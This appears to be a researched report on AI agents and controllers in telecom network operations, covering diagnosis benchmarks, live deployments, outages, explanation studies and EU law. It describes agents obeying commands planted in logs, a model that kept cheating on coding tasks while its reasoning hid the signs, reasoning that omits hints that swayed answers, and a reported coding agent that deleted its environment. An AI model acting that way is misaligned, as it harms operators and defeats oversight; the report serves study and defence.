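A language model can make more use of its knowledge of text in fault diagnosis. An early benchmark, *TN-AutoRCA* (2025), contains 530 telecom scenarios in which a model must identify the cause of a fault from alarms and a map of the equipment. *CTBench* (Yan, Dai and colleagues, 2026) instead requires agents to collect the evidence themselves. It replays recorded responses from several suppliers' equipment when an agent issues the right command. The benchmark has 126 fault-diagnosis tasks and 108 tasks in which an agent must reconstruct the path of traffic through a network.

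Senior engineers also listed the checks that each diagnosis requires. If $A^*$ is the set of expert checks and $\hat A$ the set of commands the agent ran, the evidence score is

$$\text{evidence coverage}=\frac{|A^*\cap\hat A|}{|A^*|},$$

with the checks pooled over all tasks.

| Agent and model | Correct fault diagnoses | Evidence coverage in diagnosis | Correct paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 47.6% | 51.6% | 88.0% |
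| Claude Code, Sonnet 5.5 | 34.9% | 26.8% | 32.4% |
| HermesAgent, Qwen3.7-Max | 25.4% | 35.0% | 40.7% |
| HermesAgent, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 17.5% | 41.1% | 26.9% |
| Human experts | 81.0% | – | 96.3% |

The best agent diagnosed 60 faults correctly, but in 47 of those cases it skipped at least one expert check. Operators have reason to worry about this, since someone has to justify a diagnosis before changing equipment. However, the score counts a check only if the agent ran the exact command on the exact device. Yan and colleagues tried to build tasks with one intended route, but an agent might still have found enough evidence another way, so a low score doesn't prove that a particular correct answer was a guess.

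The researchers also tested the agents on 19 faults with and without the command that reveals the fault directly. Without it, the agents had to combine indirect clues, as engineers do when telemetry is missing. The GPT-5.5 agent's correct diagnoses fell from 14 to 7, while Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5 got 14 right both times. Claude Code was weaker overall but more robust to this loss of evidence, at least on this small set of tasks.

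### Tickets about faults that don't exist

Customers and helpdesk staff often misdescribe a problem. In *FaulT-Bench*, Tseng, Bogahawatta and colleagues (2026) examined how these errors affect three agents in eight emulated networks. Claude Code used Sonnet 4.6. SADE used the same model plus diagnostic playbooks, and ReAct, a simple loop of reasoning and tool use, used GPT-5. All three had the same 22 network tools and a limit of 20 turns.

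When a real fault existed, a wrong ticket had little effect on the agents' scores. On a scale from 0 to 1 that combines correctness with the quality of the explanation, the agents averaged 0.93 with accurate tickets, 0.96 when the ticket blamed the wrong device and 0.91 when it gave the wrong cause. The real fault left evidence that the agents could find. On healthy networks, the average fell to 0.82. Agents usually disproved the reported symptom but kept looking until they found a harmless condition to blame.

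Tseng and colleagues then rewrote each of the 72 tickets about healthy networks in several styles. The table gives false alarms as a share of the runs in which the agent submitted an answer.

| Ticket about a healthy network | SADE | Claude Code | ReAct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical, suspects a cause | 24% | 11% | 16% |
| Non-technical, certain of the cause | 20% | 7% | 20% |
| Non-technical, unsure of the cause | 28% | 51% | 32% |
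| Unsure, with no addresses or device names | 34% | 74% | 45% |

Confident false claims misled agents least, probably because an agent can test a definite claim and reject it. With the vaguest tickets, Claude Code also failed to answer in 49 percent of runs, so it correctly concluded that nothing was wrong in only about 13 percent of all runs. The researchers rewrote only tickets about healthy networks, so the experiment doesn't show how well agents find a real fault from a vague ticket.

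Tseng and colleagues scored reasoning separately from answers. A second language model, GPT-5-mini, gave each diagnosis up to 10 points for support in the investigation log, 10 for sound inference and 10 for covering the essential steps, and the score was the total divided by 30. On healthy networks with standard tickets, SADE received the highest reasoning score, 0.93, but also raised the most false alarms. Its playbooks helped it collect real observations, including some of conditions that didn't matter. The 0.93 is an average that includes its correct answers, so the false alarms alone may have scored lower.

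This score measures whether the log supports an agent's stated reasons, which is different from faithfulness, or whether those reasons led to its answer. An agent may cite a full address table that does appear in the log, yet have chosen its answer because of a phrase in the ticket. The log can rule out a reason based on a reading the agent never saw, but a reading it did see may or may not have influenced the answer.

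### Planted instructions

An attacker can also plant instructions in text that the agent reads. *LogJack* (2026) tests this with error logs, using agents that debug cloud software. The model Llama 3.3 70B carried out the planted commands in 86 percent of trials in active mode. The rate may differ for a current telecom agent, since the test used cloud logs and an older model, but any agent that can't separate data from instructions has the same weakness. *NetInjectBench* (2026) applies the same kind of test to network operations.

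A false measurement can cause similar damage without an explicit command. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which misleading telemetry led operations agents to compromise their own systems. A filter that used the telemetry's structure blocked these attacks without hurting normal performance. Operators can also restrict which commands an agent may run, which limits the damage even if false data misleads the agent. Both measures would still be needed if agents explained their decisions better, because an agent that relies on a false log line can give a fluent and honest explanation of a wrong decision.

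### Testing whether stated reasons are faithful

Researchers can test faithfulness by planting an influence that they control. They ask a model the same question with and without a hint and look for cases in which the hint changes the answer. They then count how often the reasoning mentions it:

$$\text{disclosure rate}=\frac{\text{answers changed by the hint, with the hint mentioned}}{\text{answers changed by the hint}}.$$

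The test needs a correction for answers that would have changed by chance.

Anthropic researchers Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) ran this experiment in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They used multiple-choice questions and six kinds of hint, such as a user's suggested answer or a note in the question's metadata. When the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek R1 39 percent. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average than reasoning that mentioned it, so a detailed account can still be incomplete. Both models date from early 2025, and these rates may not hold for newer ones.

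METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, qualified this result in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). When the hint was so complicated that a model had to work through it in writing, the reasoning almost always showed that the model had used it. An agent diagnosing a network can be influenced by both complicated evidence and simple hints. In one FaulT-Bench scenario, a computer had the wrong network mask, which placed its gateway outside the range of addresses it could reach directly. An agent needs several steps to establish that, and its written reasoning is likely to show them. But the agent could follow a remark such as "it was the firewall last time" without mentioning it, because the remark needs no working out.

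None of the experiments with LLM-xApp, xAppGen, CTBench or FaulT-Bench measured a disclosure rate. FaulT-Bench comes closest, because its paired tickets describe the same healthy network in different words. Claude Code's false alarms rose from 7 percent when the user was certain of the cause and asked for a specific repair to 51 percent when the user did neither. The wording clearly influenced the answers. Tseng and colleagues have released the logs of every run, so someone could count how many of those diagnoses mention the wording's influence.

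### Training that makes reasoning less informative

Rewarding a model for giving clear reasons during training can make those reasons less informative, even if they look more acceptable. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained a model on programming tasks in which it sometimes cheated, and its reasoning often revealed the cheating. When they penalised reasoning that looked like cheating, strong training removed the signs from the reasoning, but much of the cheating continued.

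OpenAI reported in September 2026 that the monitorability of GPT-6 Astra's reasoning had decreased. Monitorability is how well a person or another model can use the reasoning to detect what a model is doing. A decrease can have several causes, so this report doesn't demonstrate the effect that Baker and colleagues produced. But it does mean operators can't assume a newer model will give more informative reasons, so they should repeat their tests whenever they replace the model behind an agent.

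Robustness training for a telecom agent would mean training it on misleading tickets and corrupted logs and rewarding the correct diagnosis, regardless of how the reasoning looks. An operator could easily lose this distinction in practice by adding FaulT-Bench's reasoning score to the reward. That would train the agent to satisfy the judge, and the score would no longer be an independent check.

The closest measurement of how robustness training affects reasoning comes from outside telecoms. Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to reason the same way with and without a misleading cue. Biased reasoning fell by 86 percent on new tasks with the same kind of cue, and by 37 percent on average with other kinds. Such training can make stated reasons more faithful by removing a hidden influence.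 But these figures measure how much less often a cue sways the model's reasoning, not how often the model mentions a cue that swayed it. None of the telecom experiments trained an agent this way, so the effect on a network agent's reasons is unknown.

### What an engineer can do with incomplete prose

Incomplete reasons can still be useful if an engineer can check them against a record of the agent's actions. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes a diagnosis system that logs four separate stages. Engineers could identify the stage that failed, correct it and rerun the process from there without having to trust the model's explanation of what it did.

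In an invented example, a warehouse submits the ticket "Our scanners lose their connection around noon. Last time it was the firewall." The real cause is that the network has 50 addresses for scanners and 64 try to connect when the shifts overlap. In one run, the agent inspects the firewall, then reads the address server's log and reports that the server has run out of addresses. The agent doesn't mention that the ticket led it to check the firewall first. This omission is harmless because the engineer can check the diagnosis without knowing that. The log shows 50 addresses in use and 14 refused requests, and when the engineer repeats the noon requests on an emulated copy of the network with 100 addresses, all the scanners connect.

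In another run, the agent blames a firewall rule and recommends deleting it. The rule exists, but the tool log shows that it blocked no packets at noon and that the agent never opened the address server's log. The engineer can also reject this plausible diagnosis without knowing why the agent made it.

The engineer cannot tell from the prose or the log why the agent stopped at the firewall, which matters for preventing the next mistake. The engineer could run the agent 20 times with the ticket's last sentence and 20 times without it. If the agent blames the firewall 15 times with the sentence and 3 times without, the sentence probably caused about 12 of the 15 errors. The engineer might then require the agent to check the address server before changing any firewall. At FaulT-Bench's average of six minutes per run, the 40 runs would take four hours, and at its average prices for completed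 runs they would cost between 5 and 18 dollars.

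## Evidence from operating networks and their engineers

By late 2026, AI was changing settings in several live mobile networks, mostly for narrow tasks and more slowly than an xApp acts. Operators publish how many changes these systems make but seldom how many were mistakes. Outage reports describe failures in much more detail. The best-documented outages show how unusual inputs get into a working network and how long engineers can take to recognise them, although these outages didn't result from a learned controller's decision.

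### What the autonomy levels measure

TM Forum, an association of telecom operators and suppliers, grades the automation of networks from 0 to 5.

| Level | Name | Who does the work |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Manual | People do everything |
| 1 | Assisted | Software repeats tasks that people have set up |
| 2 | Partial autonomy | Software runs some equipment under fixed rules |
| 3 | Conditional autonomy | Software also detects changes and adjusts certain parts of the network |
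| 4 | High autonomy | Software analyses, predicts and decides across several parts of the network, in selected situations |
| 5 | Full autonomy | Software does this for every service and situation |

The levels describe how people and software divide the work, not how robust or interpretable the software is. A Level 4 system could use a neural network or readable rules, such as the decision trees in AT&T's Auric, and either could produce a poor setting for an unfamiliar site.

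An operator may also reach a level for only one task. Digital Nasional Berhad (DNB), which runs a national 5G network in Malaysia, obtained Level 4 validation for three of TM Forum's five categories of radio fault: equipment, communications and environmental faults. According to Voice&Data's *Ericsson, DNB advance autonomous 5G network operations in Malaysia*, DNB estimates that these make up 98 percent of its everyday incidents. If TM Forum uses the standard telecom alarm types, the other two categories are poor service quality and processing errors, which include software faults. Such faults may be rare but still cause a large share of the lost service, so the three validated categories may account for less than 98 percent of the harm.

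According to DNB, only six operators worldwide held two of these partial Level 4 validations in October 2026. Verizon still describes Level 4 as a goal, and Telecompaper's *NGMN outlines agentic AI roadmap towards Level 4 autonomy in mobile networks* describes an industry alliance's plans for reaching it. NVIDIA's *How Telcos Build Autonomous Networks with Agentic AI* puts typical network operations at Level 2 to 3. NVIDIA has an interest in this estimate because it sells products for the higher levels, but the estimate agrees with what the operators report.

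### Systems that already change live networks

Deutsche Telekom has published the fullest description of a deployed agent. Its RAN Guardian Agent, which uses Google's Gemini language models, went live in Germany in November 2025. The company describes three agents that work in sequence. The first searches public sources, such as online directories and social media, for upcoming events and estimates their size and location. The second checks whether nearby antennas can handle the expected traffic, monitors them during the event and recommends measures if the load is high. The third carries out these measures, for instance by reallocating network resources or adjusting configurations, and records the results.

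In its first month, the agent started more than 100 corrective actions at Christmas markets. During the 2026 Carnival season, it checked 611 mobile sites near about 130 events, and Deutsche Telekom reports that only five reached peak load and needed adjustment. Identifying the sites that need no change is useful, but Carnival tested the agent's changes at fewer than 1 percent of the sites.

The company does not report how many actions were unnecessary or harmful, or what happened at comparable sites without the agent. Suppose that none of the first 100 actions did any harm. If each action independently had a 3 percent chance of causing harm, the probability of such a clean record would still be

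$$0.97^{100}\approx0.05,$$

so 100 good actions can't rule out a rate of harm just under 3 percent. The time savings are also imprecise. One announcement mentions a reduction from roughly an hour to a few minutes, and the other a reduction from hours to around a minute.

The agent's first step creates an unusual opening for manipulation, because anyone can advertise an event that doesn't exist. Deutsche Telekom says that the agent automatically verifies what it finds, but doesn't explain how. A false listing would probably do little damage if the agent changed a site only after measuring high load there. It could do more if the agent moved capacity away from another area based only on an expected crowd. The published description doesn't make clear which of these the agent does.

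T-Mobile in the United States reports many more changes, with over 11,000 automatic capacity adjustments in 12 cities during the football World Cup (Tomás, 2026, *T-Mobile uses AI to reshape network investment and resilience*). If they were spread over the tournament's 39 days, the system made about one every five minutes. The total doesn't show whether customers got better service than they would have had with fixed settings.

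T-Mobile also adjusts antennas automatically when neighbouring sites fail, so that the remaining sites cover part of the gap. Its technology chief told Reuters that after a winter storm in January 2026, this system restored coverage to about 66 percent of customers within an hour and 90 percent within eight hours (CNA, *AT&T, T-Mobile tighten AI guardrails as autonomous networks remain years away*). EconoTimes' *AT&T, T-Mobile Expand AI Network Tasks* (2026) reports that the company published figures of 68 and 98 percent, which would leave 2 percent of customers without coverage after eight hours instead of 10 percent. Both sets of figures come from T-Mobile, and neither separates the effect of the automation from that of repair crews. Operators have also long used fixed rules to adjust antennas, so the result can't be credited to a learned model without knowing how the system chooses its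 settings.

AT&T uses AI to analyse trouble tickets and suggest repairs, and in some cases the software carries out the repair. Verizon wrote an rApp that has replaced manual work in certain handovers for home internet customers. TelecomTV's *What's up with… Verizon, Deutsche Telekom, ETSI* reports that Verizon has also demonstrated AI control of antenna beams and traffic steering in a live environment, and plans to install Ericsson's controller for such applications nationwide. Verizon will also test an application called Root Cause Explainer. Researchers could use that test to find out whether explanations help engineers in a real operations centre, but no results are available yet.

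Control at the fastest timescale is less advanced. The Bahraini operator Batelco plans to try an AI system from Ericsson that adapts transmissions to the state of the radio link, according to TelecomTV's *The week in AI-native telco (31 Oct-6 Nov 2026)* (2026). Deutsche Telekom (2026) and Nokia have tested a model that runs inside a base station's receiver and estimates the radio channel. It raised uplink throughput by 10 to 15 percent in two laboratories, and the companies planned a field trial. They reported larger gains in more complex radio conditions, which is encouraging for robustness, but a laboratory can only reproduce conditions its engineers have thought of.

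### Human approval in practice

Deutsche Telekom intends to keep human approval for critical changes as it automates more of its network, according to Tomás (2026), in *Deutsche Telekom expands agentic AI from RAN to network-wide automation*. Its announcements describe the RAN Guardian Agent as reallocating resources and adjusting configurations on its own, but they don't list the changes that count as critical. An outsider therefore can't tell whether the agent needs human approval before, for example, reducing the capacity of one cell to help another.

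This boundary matters more for Deutsche Telekom's next system, MINDR, which is meant to diagnose and repair faults across the radio, transport and core networks. A bad change in the core can cut off the whole country, whereas a bad radio setting may affect only one neighbourhood. In early 2026, the company planned the first production releases for later that year. It promises "explainable" repairs but hasn't published a test of the explanations.

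AT&T's technology chief, Jeremy Legg, told Reuters that complex problems still require people and that a fully autonomous network is "years away". NVIDIA likewise advises operators to set approval thresholds in higher-risk areas. These statements give little indication of how well engineers would review the changes they approve. If an engineer spent two minutes on each of T-Mobile's World Cup adjustments, the reviews would take more than nine hours a day. An operator could staff this, but after hundreds of harmless changes an engineer may start to approve them without looking closely.

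The consultancy Thoughtworks noticed this risk in its own IT operations. Its *Decision models and the possibility of NoOps* says the firm first attached an AI suggestion to every support ticket, then let AI answer low-risk requests first. At that stage, the main worry became whether reviewers were still checking the output or simply approving it. A year later, staff no longer intervened in individual tasks. This is one company's experience, reported without measurements, and a support ticket is less dangerous than a change to a core router. But it suggests that a rule requiring approval can remain in force after the approval has stopped being much of a check.

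In *Autonomous networks are one thing*, Pearce (2026) asks how much autonomy operators can allow if they can't prove what an agent did, why it did it, and whether it stayed within its limits. A reliable log can show what the agent did, and comparing the log with the agent's permissions can show whether it stayed within its limits. The reason for the action is much harder to prove, as the experiments with language models' stated reasons showed.

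### Cloudflare's oversized feature file

Cloudflare operates a network that carries traffic between websites and their visitors. One of its services uses a learned model to score how likely each request is to come from a person rather than a program. The model reads a file listing its input features, and Cloudflare sends out a new version of the file every few minutes. On 18 November 2025, a faulty version caused what Cloudflare (2025) called its worst outage since 2019.

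The fault began with a change in database permissions. The query that built the feature file retrieved a table's columns without specifying a database. After the change, the query also had access to the underlying copies of the table in a second database, so it returned many columns more than once. The software had set aside memory for at most 200 features, and the file grew beyond that limit. On Cloudflare's newer servers, this caused a fatal error that crashed the program that handles web traffic.

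| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:05 | Engineers change the database permissions |
| 11:28 | First errors on customers' traffic |
| 11:31 | An automated test detects the problem |
| 11:32 | Engineers start to investigate, at first in a storage service |
| 13:05 | A bypass reduces the damage |
| 13:37 | Engineers are confident that the feature file is the trigger |
| 14:24 | They stop new files and successfully test an old one |
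| 14:30 | Most traffic flows again |
| 17:06 | All services work normally |

The text of Cloudflare's report puts the start of the outage at 11:20, but the report's timeline puts it at 11:28. ThousandEyes (2025), a company that monitors internet services, saw failures from about 11:30, closer to the later time. It also found that servers were returning errors while the network connections to them still worked. These observations are independent evidence of the symptoms, but the account of the cause comes from Cloudflare.

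The report's figures are also inconsistent. Cloudflare normally used about 60 features and says the file doubled in size, which would give about 120, well under the limit of 200. Either the number of rows must have more than tripled, or the normal file contained many more rows than the model used. The basic explanation is still credible because restoring an old file ended the failures.

Engineers took 129 minutes from the first errors to become confident about the trigger, and most traffic recovered 53 minutes later, so diagnosis took up about 70 percent of the main outage. One reason diagnosis took so long was that the network kept recovering. Cloudflare was updating its database gradually, and the file was faulty only if the query ran on an updated part. When half of the database had been updated, each new file was equally likely to be good or bad, so the network could fail or recover every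 five minutes. This looked like an intermittent attack. Two other things made an attack seem more plausible: Cloudflare's status page, which runs on other companies' equipment, happened to fail at the same time, and the engineers had recently dealt with a series of large attacks.

An unusual input caused the outage, but it differs from the ones that researchers usually study. Nobody had altered a web request to deceive the model, and the model hadn't met a new kind of visitor. Adversarial training would not have helped, because it changes the values of the features and leaves the list of features alone. A simple check on the file would have worked. If $n$ is the number of rows and $u$ the number of different features among them, the software could accept a new file only if

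$$n=u\quad\text{and}\quad n\le200,$$

and otherwise keep using the last good one. The first condition matters because it would also catch a file with 60 features listed twice, which the size limit would let through. Cloudflare responded along these lines and decided to check its own configuration files as strictly as files from users. It also planned more switches for turning off individual functions across its network.

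Attribution methods would also have helped little, because the newer servers crashed before they produced a score to explain. A display of the file's version and row count next to the error rate would have helped more. If it had shown errors starting with each bad file and stopping with each good one, engineers would have had a strong reason to suspect the file before they suspected an attacker.

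Cloudflare's older servers kept running but gave every request a score of zero, the value for an obvious bot, so customers who blocked bots would have turned away many real visitors. This failure is harder to notice than a crash because the software still returns a permitted value. A slicing controller could fail in the same way if missing readings made it fall back to one default allocation. Its outputs and many explanations of them would then be perfectly stable despite the failure.

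Cloudflare's debugging systems also added to the load. They automatically attached extra information to each error, and there were so many errors that this used enough processing power to slow responses. An operator that computes an explanation for every alarm could have the same problem, since alarms multiply when the network has the least capacity to spare.

Sending out the file quickly made sense because attackers change their methods, which makes a model with old features less accurate. Frequent updates protect against this distribution shift, but they can also spread a bad file to every server within minutes. Trying each update on a few servers first would reduce the damage but delay the full rollout slightly.

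### Outages without a learned model

Conventional automation, with no learned model involved, can fail in much the same way. In October 2025, a large part of Amazon's cloud service broke down after two copies of a program that maintains internet addresses interfered with each other. According to Amazon's summary, one copy ran late and installed an old list of addresses for a central database service, and the other then deleted that list as outdated. Other systems could not find the database for almost three hours. The program could not restore the deleted addresses, so engineers had to do it by hand.

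In July 2022, the Canadian operator Rogers lost its mobile and internet services across the country, which affected more than 12 million customers. During an upgrade, staff had removed a filter from some routers, and a flood of routing information overwhelmed the core of the network. Xona Partners, which reviewed the outage for Canada's telecom regulator, found that engineers also lost the management network they normally used to reach the routers, because it depended on the same core. They took about 14 hours to find the cause. An explanation is useful in such an outage only if engineers can get it while the network is down.

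The Rogers review also describes how an algorithm lowered the upgrade's risk rating from high to low because the earlier phases had gone well. The sixth phase, which removed the filter, was a different kind of change, so those successes were poor evidence about its risk. The review doesn't describe the algorithm as a learned model, but a learned model could easily make the same mistake if most of its training examples were harmless changes.

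In 2026, the Australian operator Telstra had a nationwide mobile outage because a time server was wrong by almost 20 years. The size of the error suggests that a GPS week count had reset, since older GPS signals restart the count from zero every 1,024 weeks, or about 19.6 years. TelecomTV's *What's up with… Telstra, Verizon, AT&T* reports that the supplier had warned Telstra months earlier that the server needed an upgrade or replacement, and that Telstra admitted to a government inquiry that it had ignored the warning. Nothing in this account involves a learned model. Better explanations wouldn't solve this problem, because the warning was already clear and correct and nobody acted on it.

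### Has an AI controller's decision caused an outage?

No official or first-hand report appears to attribute a major network outage to a learned controller's decision, though some websites do blame AI. ABC Money's *Inside The Verizon Outage That Was Caused By A Single Line Of AI Code* (2026) attributes Verizon's outage of 14 January 2026 to a line of AI-written code in a software update. It claims that Verizon confirmed this, but it links to no statement and names no one. Even if the story were true, the fault would lie in how Verizon wrote and tested its software, because no controller was making decisions from live readings.

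ABC Money's *A Nationwide Sprint Outage In The U.S. May Have Been An AI Failure* (2026) isn't usable evidence, because it relies on unnamed insiders and describes customers of Sprint, a brand that T-Mobile retired in 2020. The article also retells a story about an AI coding agent at Amazon that deleted and rebuilt its working environment, which disrupted a cloud service for 13 hours. By this account, Amazon blamed "user error, not AI error" because someone had given the agent too many permissions. User error and AI error could both have contributed, since the agent chose the action and its permissions allowed it. An investigator would need the log of the agent's instructions and commands to divide the responsibility.

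The lack of a confirmed case is weak evidence that learned controllers are safe. Large outages are rare, and few networks gave AI much authority before 2025. Companies also decide how much to publish. In *Eight outages in six days*, Nandlall (2026) examined in November 2026 a cluster of failures at Microsoft, Apple, the US aviation authority and elsewhere, and had to consider explanations as different as a coordinated attack and the faster pace of software changes.

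A bad decision by a radio controller also probably wouldn't look like an outage. If the controller gave the low-latency slice 1 block instead of 11 for ten minutes, some customers would notice delays, the operator might correct the setting, and nobody outside the company would hear about it. Near misses, in which an engineer or a limit stopped a harmful change, are even less visible. Operators have records of these events, and without them outsiders can't calculate a failure rate or compare readable controllers with neural ones.

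### What engineers do with explanations

Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, surveyed 20 people who work in security operations centres and interviewed 21. Many alarms described real but harmless activity, such as an unusual task that an administrator was supposed to perform, and analysts needed information about their own organisation to recognise it. They wanted alarms to be explainable, reliable and specific to their situation. A list of the features that influenced a model's decision provides only part of this. If an alarm lists a high packet count, the analyst still has to know that a backup runs every night at two to recognise the traffic as harmless.

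These reports cover what people want from explanations, which can differ from what they do with them. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) watched 11 data scientists use explanation tools, including SHAP, to look for problems in a data set and a model, and then surveyed 197 more. Many trusted the tools too much, and few could accurately describe what the charts showed. Data scientists have more training in such charts than most network engineers do, so an operator can't assume its engineers will understand a SHAP chart without help.

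Explanations can make people more willing to accept bad advice. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) asked 199 people to replace ingredients in meals to reduce carbohydrates, with advice from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Participants followed wrong advice less often when the design made them think first, for example by asking for their own decision before showing the AI's, than when it just showed the advice with an explanation. They also liked the most effective designs least, which is a reason not to choose an explanation by ratings like those the 65 students gave saliency maps.

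Asking an engineer to decide first takes time, which is short during an outage. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues (2024) tested different kinds of AI help on people solving logic puzzles. Time pressure changed which kind worked best, and people who tended to rely too much on the AI used the help differently from those who didn't. An explanation that works well in an unhurried test may therefore work badly in an operations centre during an outage.

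None of these experiments had network engineers diagnose a misbehaving radio controller. Puzzles and recipes also have correct answers that a researcher can score immediately, while engineers may have to act on incomplete readings and wait to see whether the network recovers. The results justify measuring an engineer's accuracy, speed and confidence separately, but they don't show how large the effects would be in a network.

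## How to test robustness and explanations together

A controller can pass a robustness test and an explanation test and still make harmful changes with convincing explanations. Neither European law nor the telecom standards clearly require a test that would find such cases. The experiments on images, traffic data and testbeds already contain most of what such a test needs.

### What European law requires

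The European Union's AI Act places strict duties on AI systems that it classes as high-risk, including those intended as safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure. *Recital 55 Classification of high-risk AI systems in critical infrastructure*, on ai-act-law.eu, shows that the Act defines this infrastructure by a list in another EU directive. The list includes providers of public communication networks, so a slicing controller's high-risk status depends on whether it is a safety component.

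The EU rewrote the definition of a safety component in July 2026. The term now covers a part that is meant to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property, or one whose failure endangers them, according to the official text in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Systems used solely for purposes like performance optimisation, service efficiency or automation don't qualify, unless their failure would endanger health and safety. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* points out that a test based on consequences can include systems that seem unrelated to safety.

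The examples in the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* suggest that most network controllers are not high-risk. The Commission counts a fire-alarm controller in a cloud computing centre as high-risk, but not systems that optimise a network, predict its load or manage trouble tickets. A controller's classification could change if one of the slices carried emergency calls, because a bad allocation might then delay an ambulance. The Commission counts a traffic-control system as high-risk partly because its failure could obstruct emergency services. But it excludes a forecasting system whose errors could disturb the electricity supply, because the link to harm is indirect. These two examples could support opposite conclusions about an emergency slice.

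These examples are based on the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), and a final version could change which systems count as high-risk. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* calls the draft's conditions a "narrow gateway" to high-risk status. According to Addleshaw Goddard's *EU AI Act draft Commission guidelines classification high risk AI systems*, human involvement doesn't affect the classification, so operators can't avoid high-risk status by having an engineer approve each change.

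If a controller is high-risk, four articles matter most for robustness and explanations.

| Article | What it provides |
|---|---|
| 13 | The operator must be able to interpret the system's output and use it appropriately. The instructions must state the accuracy and robustness for which the supplier tested the system. |
| 14 | The people who oversee the system must be able to understand its limits, watch for over-reliance on it, and override or stop it. |
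| 15 | The system must have appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout its life, including resistance to faults and to inputs altered to deceive it. |
| 86 | People whom a high-risk system's decision significantly affects can ask for an explanation, but not if the system belongs to the critical-infrastructure class. |

Because of the exception in Article 86, a customer whose video stalls after a slicing decision has no right to an explanation under that article, even if the controller is high-risk. The operator still needs an explanation for its own staff under Articles 13 and 14.

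Article 15 sets no numerical threshold and leaves it to the Commission to encourage suitable benchmarks. A supplier could therefore measure robustness and the quality of explanations in separate experiments, on different inputs. The article also addresses feedback, in which a system's outputs affect its later inputs, but only for systems that keep learning after deployment. The slicing controller learns offline, so this rule wouldn't cover it, even though each allocation changes the queues it reads next.

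The 2026 amendments left these four articles unchanged but delayed the duties. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives the new date for this class of system as 2 December 2027, instead of 2 August 2026. A system already in use by then comes under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities have a separate deadline. An operator could install a controller in November 2027 and stay outside the rules for years. It is less clear whether retraining the same network every month would count as a significant design change.

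Another amendment links Article 15 to the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which covers the security of digital products. A high-risk system that meets the relevant conditions of that act automatically satisfies the cybersecurity part of Article 15. The supplier must still show that the system is accurate and robust, for example when traffic changes without an attack.

### What the telecom industry asks for

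ETSI, the European telecom standards body, has a framework for automated networks called Zero-touch Service Management. In October 2025, Soundrarajan and colleagues described adding explainability and robustness checks to this framework as a research direction, which implies that it had no standard test for either. ETSI's baseline security requirements for AI, TS 104 223, focus more on attacks and secure development than on the quality of explanations.

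The O-RAN Alliance describes a workflow for collecting data and then training, deploying and monitoring a model. Soundrarajan and colleagues propose adding verification to this workflow. If a model failed, the operator would update, remove or replace it, or call in an engineer. They also argue that testing models one at a time isn't enough, because many applications act on the same radio network. An allocation that works well alone may cause trouble when another xApp is moving users between cells.

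3GPP, which writes the 4G and 5G standards, specifies in TS 28.105 how operators manage the training, testing and performance of models. An earlier 3GPP study, TR 28.908, discusses explainability, fairness and robustness as separate aspects of trustworthy machine learning. 3GPP does not appear to have a measure that requires both an acceptable action and a faithful explanation in the same case.

Ericsson's *Trustworthy AI for Telecom Systems* (June 2026) recommends adversarial training and two kinds of robustness test. In an invariance test, engineers alter the input in a way that shouldn't affect the output and check that the output stays the same. In a directional expectation test, they make a change with a predictable effect, such as filling the low-latency buffer, and check that the output moves in the expected direction.

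The paper treats explanations separately. Its main example is a reinforcement-learning agent that saves energy by switching antennas on and off. Before deployment, engineers used SHAP to check which readings influenced the agent. After the agent was deployed in a customer's network, they used the tool Autonomous Policy Explanations to summarise its behaviour in sentences. In one summary, the figure "86%" follows a statement that the agent activates an antenna when throughput on layer 2 is low.

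The paper doesn't explain this percentage, which could be the share of activations that occurred when throughput was low or the share of low-throughput intervals that led to an activation. Suppose layer-2 throughput was low in 1,000 intervals, and the agent activated an antenna in 100 of those and in 16 other intervals. Low throughput then accompanied 86 percent of activations, but only 10 percent of low-throughput intervals led to one. An engineer who took 86 percent as the chance of an activation when throughput is low would expect far too many activations.

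Ericsson sets no joint measure either, but its robustness tests would need only a small addition. When engineers alter an input and check the action, they could also check the explanations from before and after the alteration. If the action should stay the same, the explanation should usually stay similar. If the action should change, the explanation should identify the readings that changed it.

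### Why two separate pass rates aren't enough

Suppose a tester runs a controller on 1,000 altered cases. It takes an acceptable action in 900 of them, and its explanation is faithful in 850. If $p$ and $q$ are the two pass rates, the share of cases that pass both tests lies within the limits

$$\max(0,\;p+q-1)\;\le\;P(\text{both})\;\le\;\min(p,q).$$

With $p=0.90$ and $q=0.85$, between 750 and 850 cases pass both. The two extremes describe very different controllers.

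| Action and explanation | Fewest joint passes | Most joint passes |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable action, faithful explanation | 750 | 850 |
| Acceptable action, unfaithful explanation | 150 | 50 |
| Unacceptable action, faithful explanation | 100 | 0 |
| Unacceptable action, unfaithful explanation | 0 | 100 |

The controller with 850 joint passes looks better, but its explanations are wrong for all 100 of its unacceptable actions. The other controller explains each of its failures faithfully, so an engineer has a better chance of finding the cause. A joint pass rate is more informative than two separate rates, but it doesn't show whether the explanations of failures are faithful, so testers should publish all four counts.

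Even these counts don't show whether an explanation is convincing. Suppose an intruder falsely reports that the low-latency slice's buffer is empty, and the controller cuts that slice from 11 blocks to 3. An explanation that cites the empty buffer is faithful, because the controller did use that reading, but it may well persuade an engineer to approve a harmful action. An unfaithful explanation can be equally persuasive if it cites a plausible cause.

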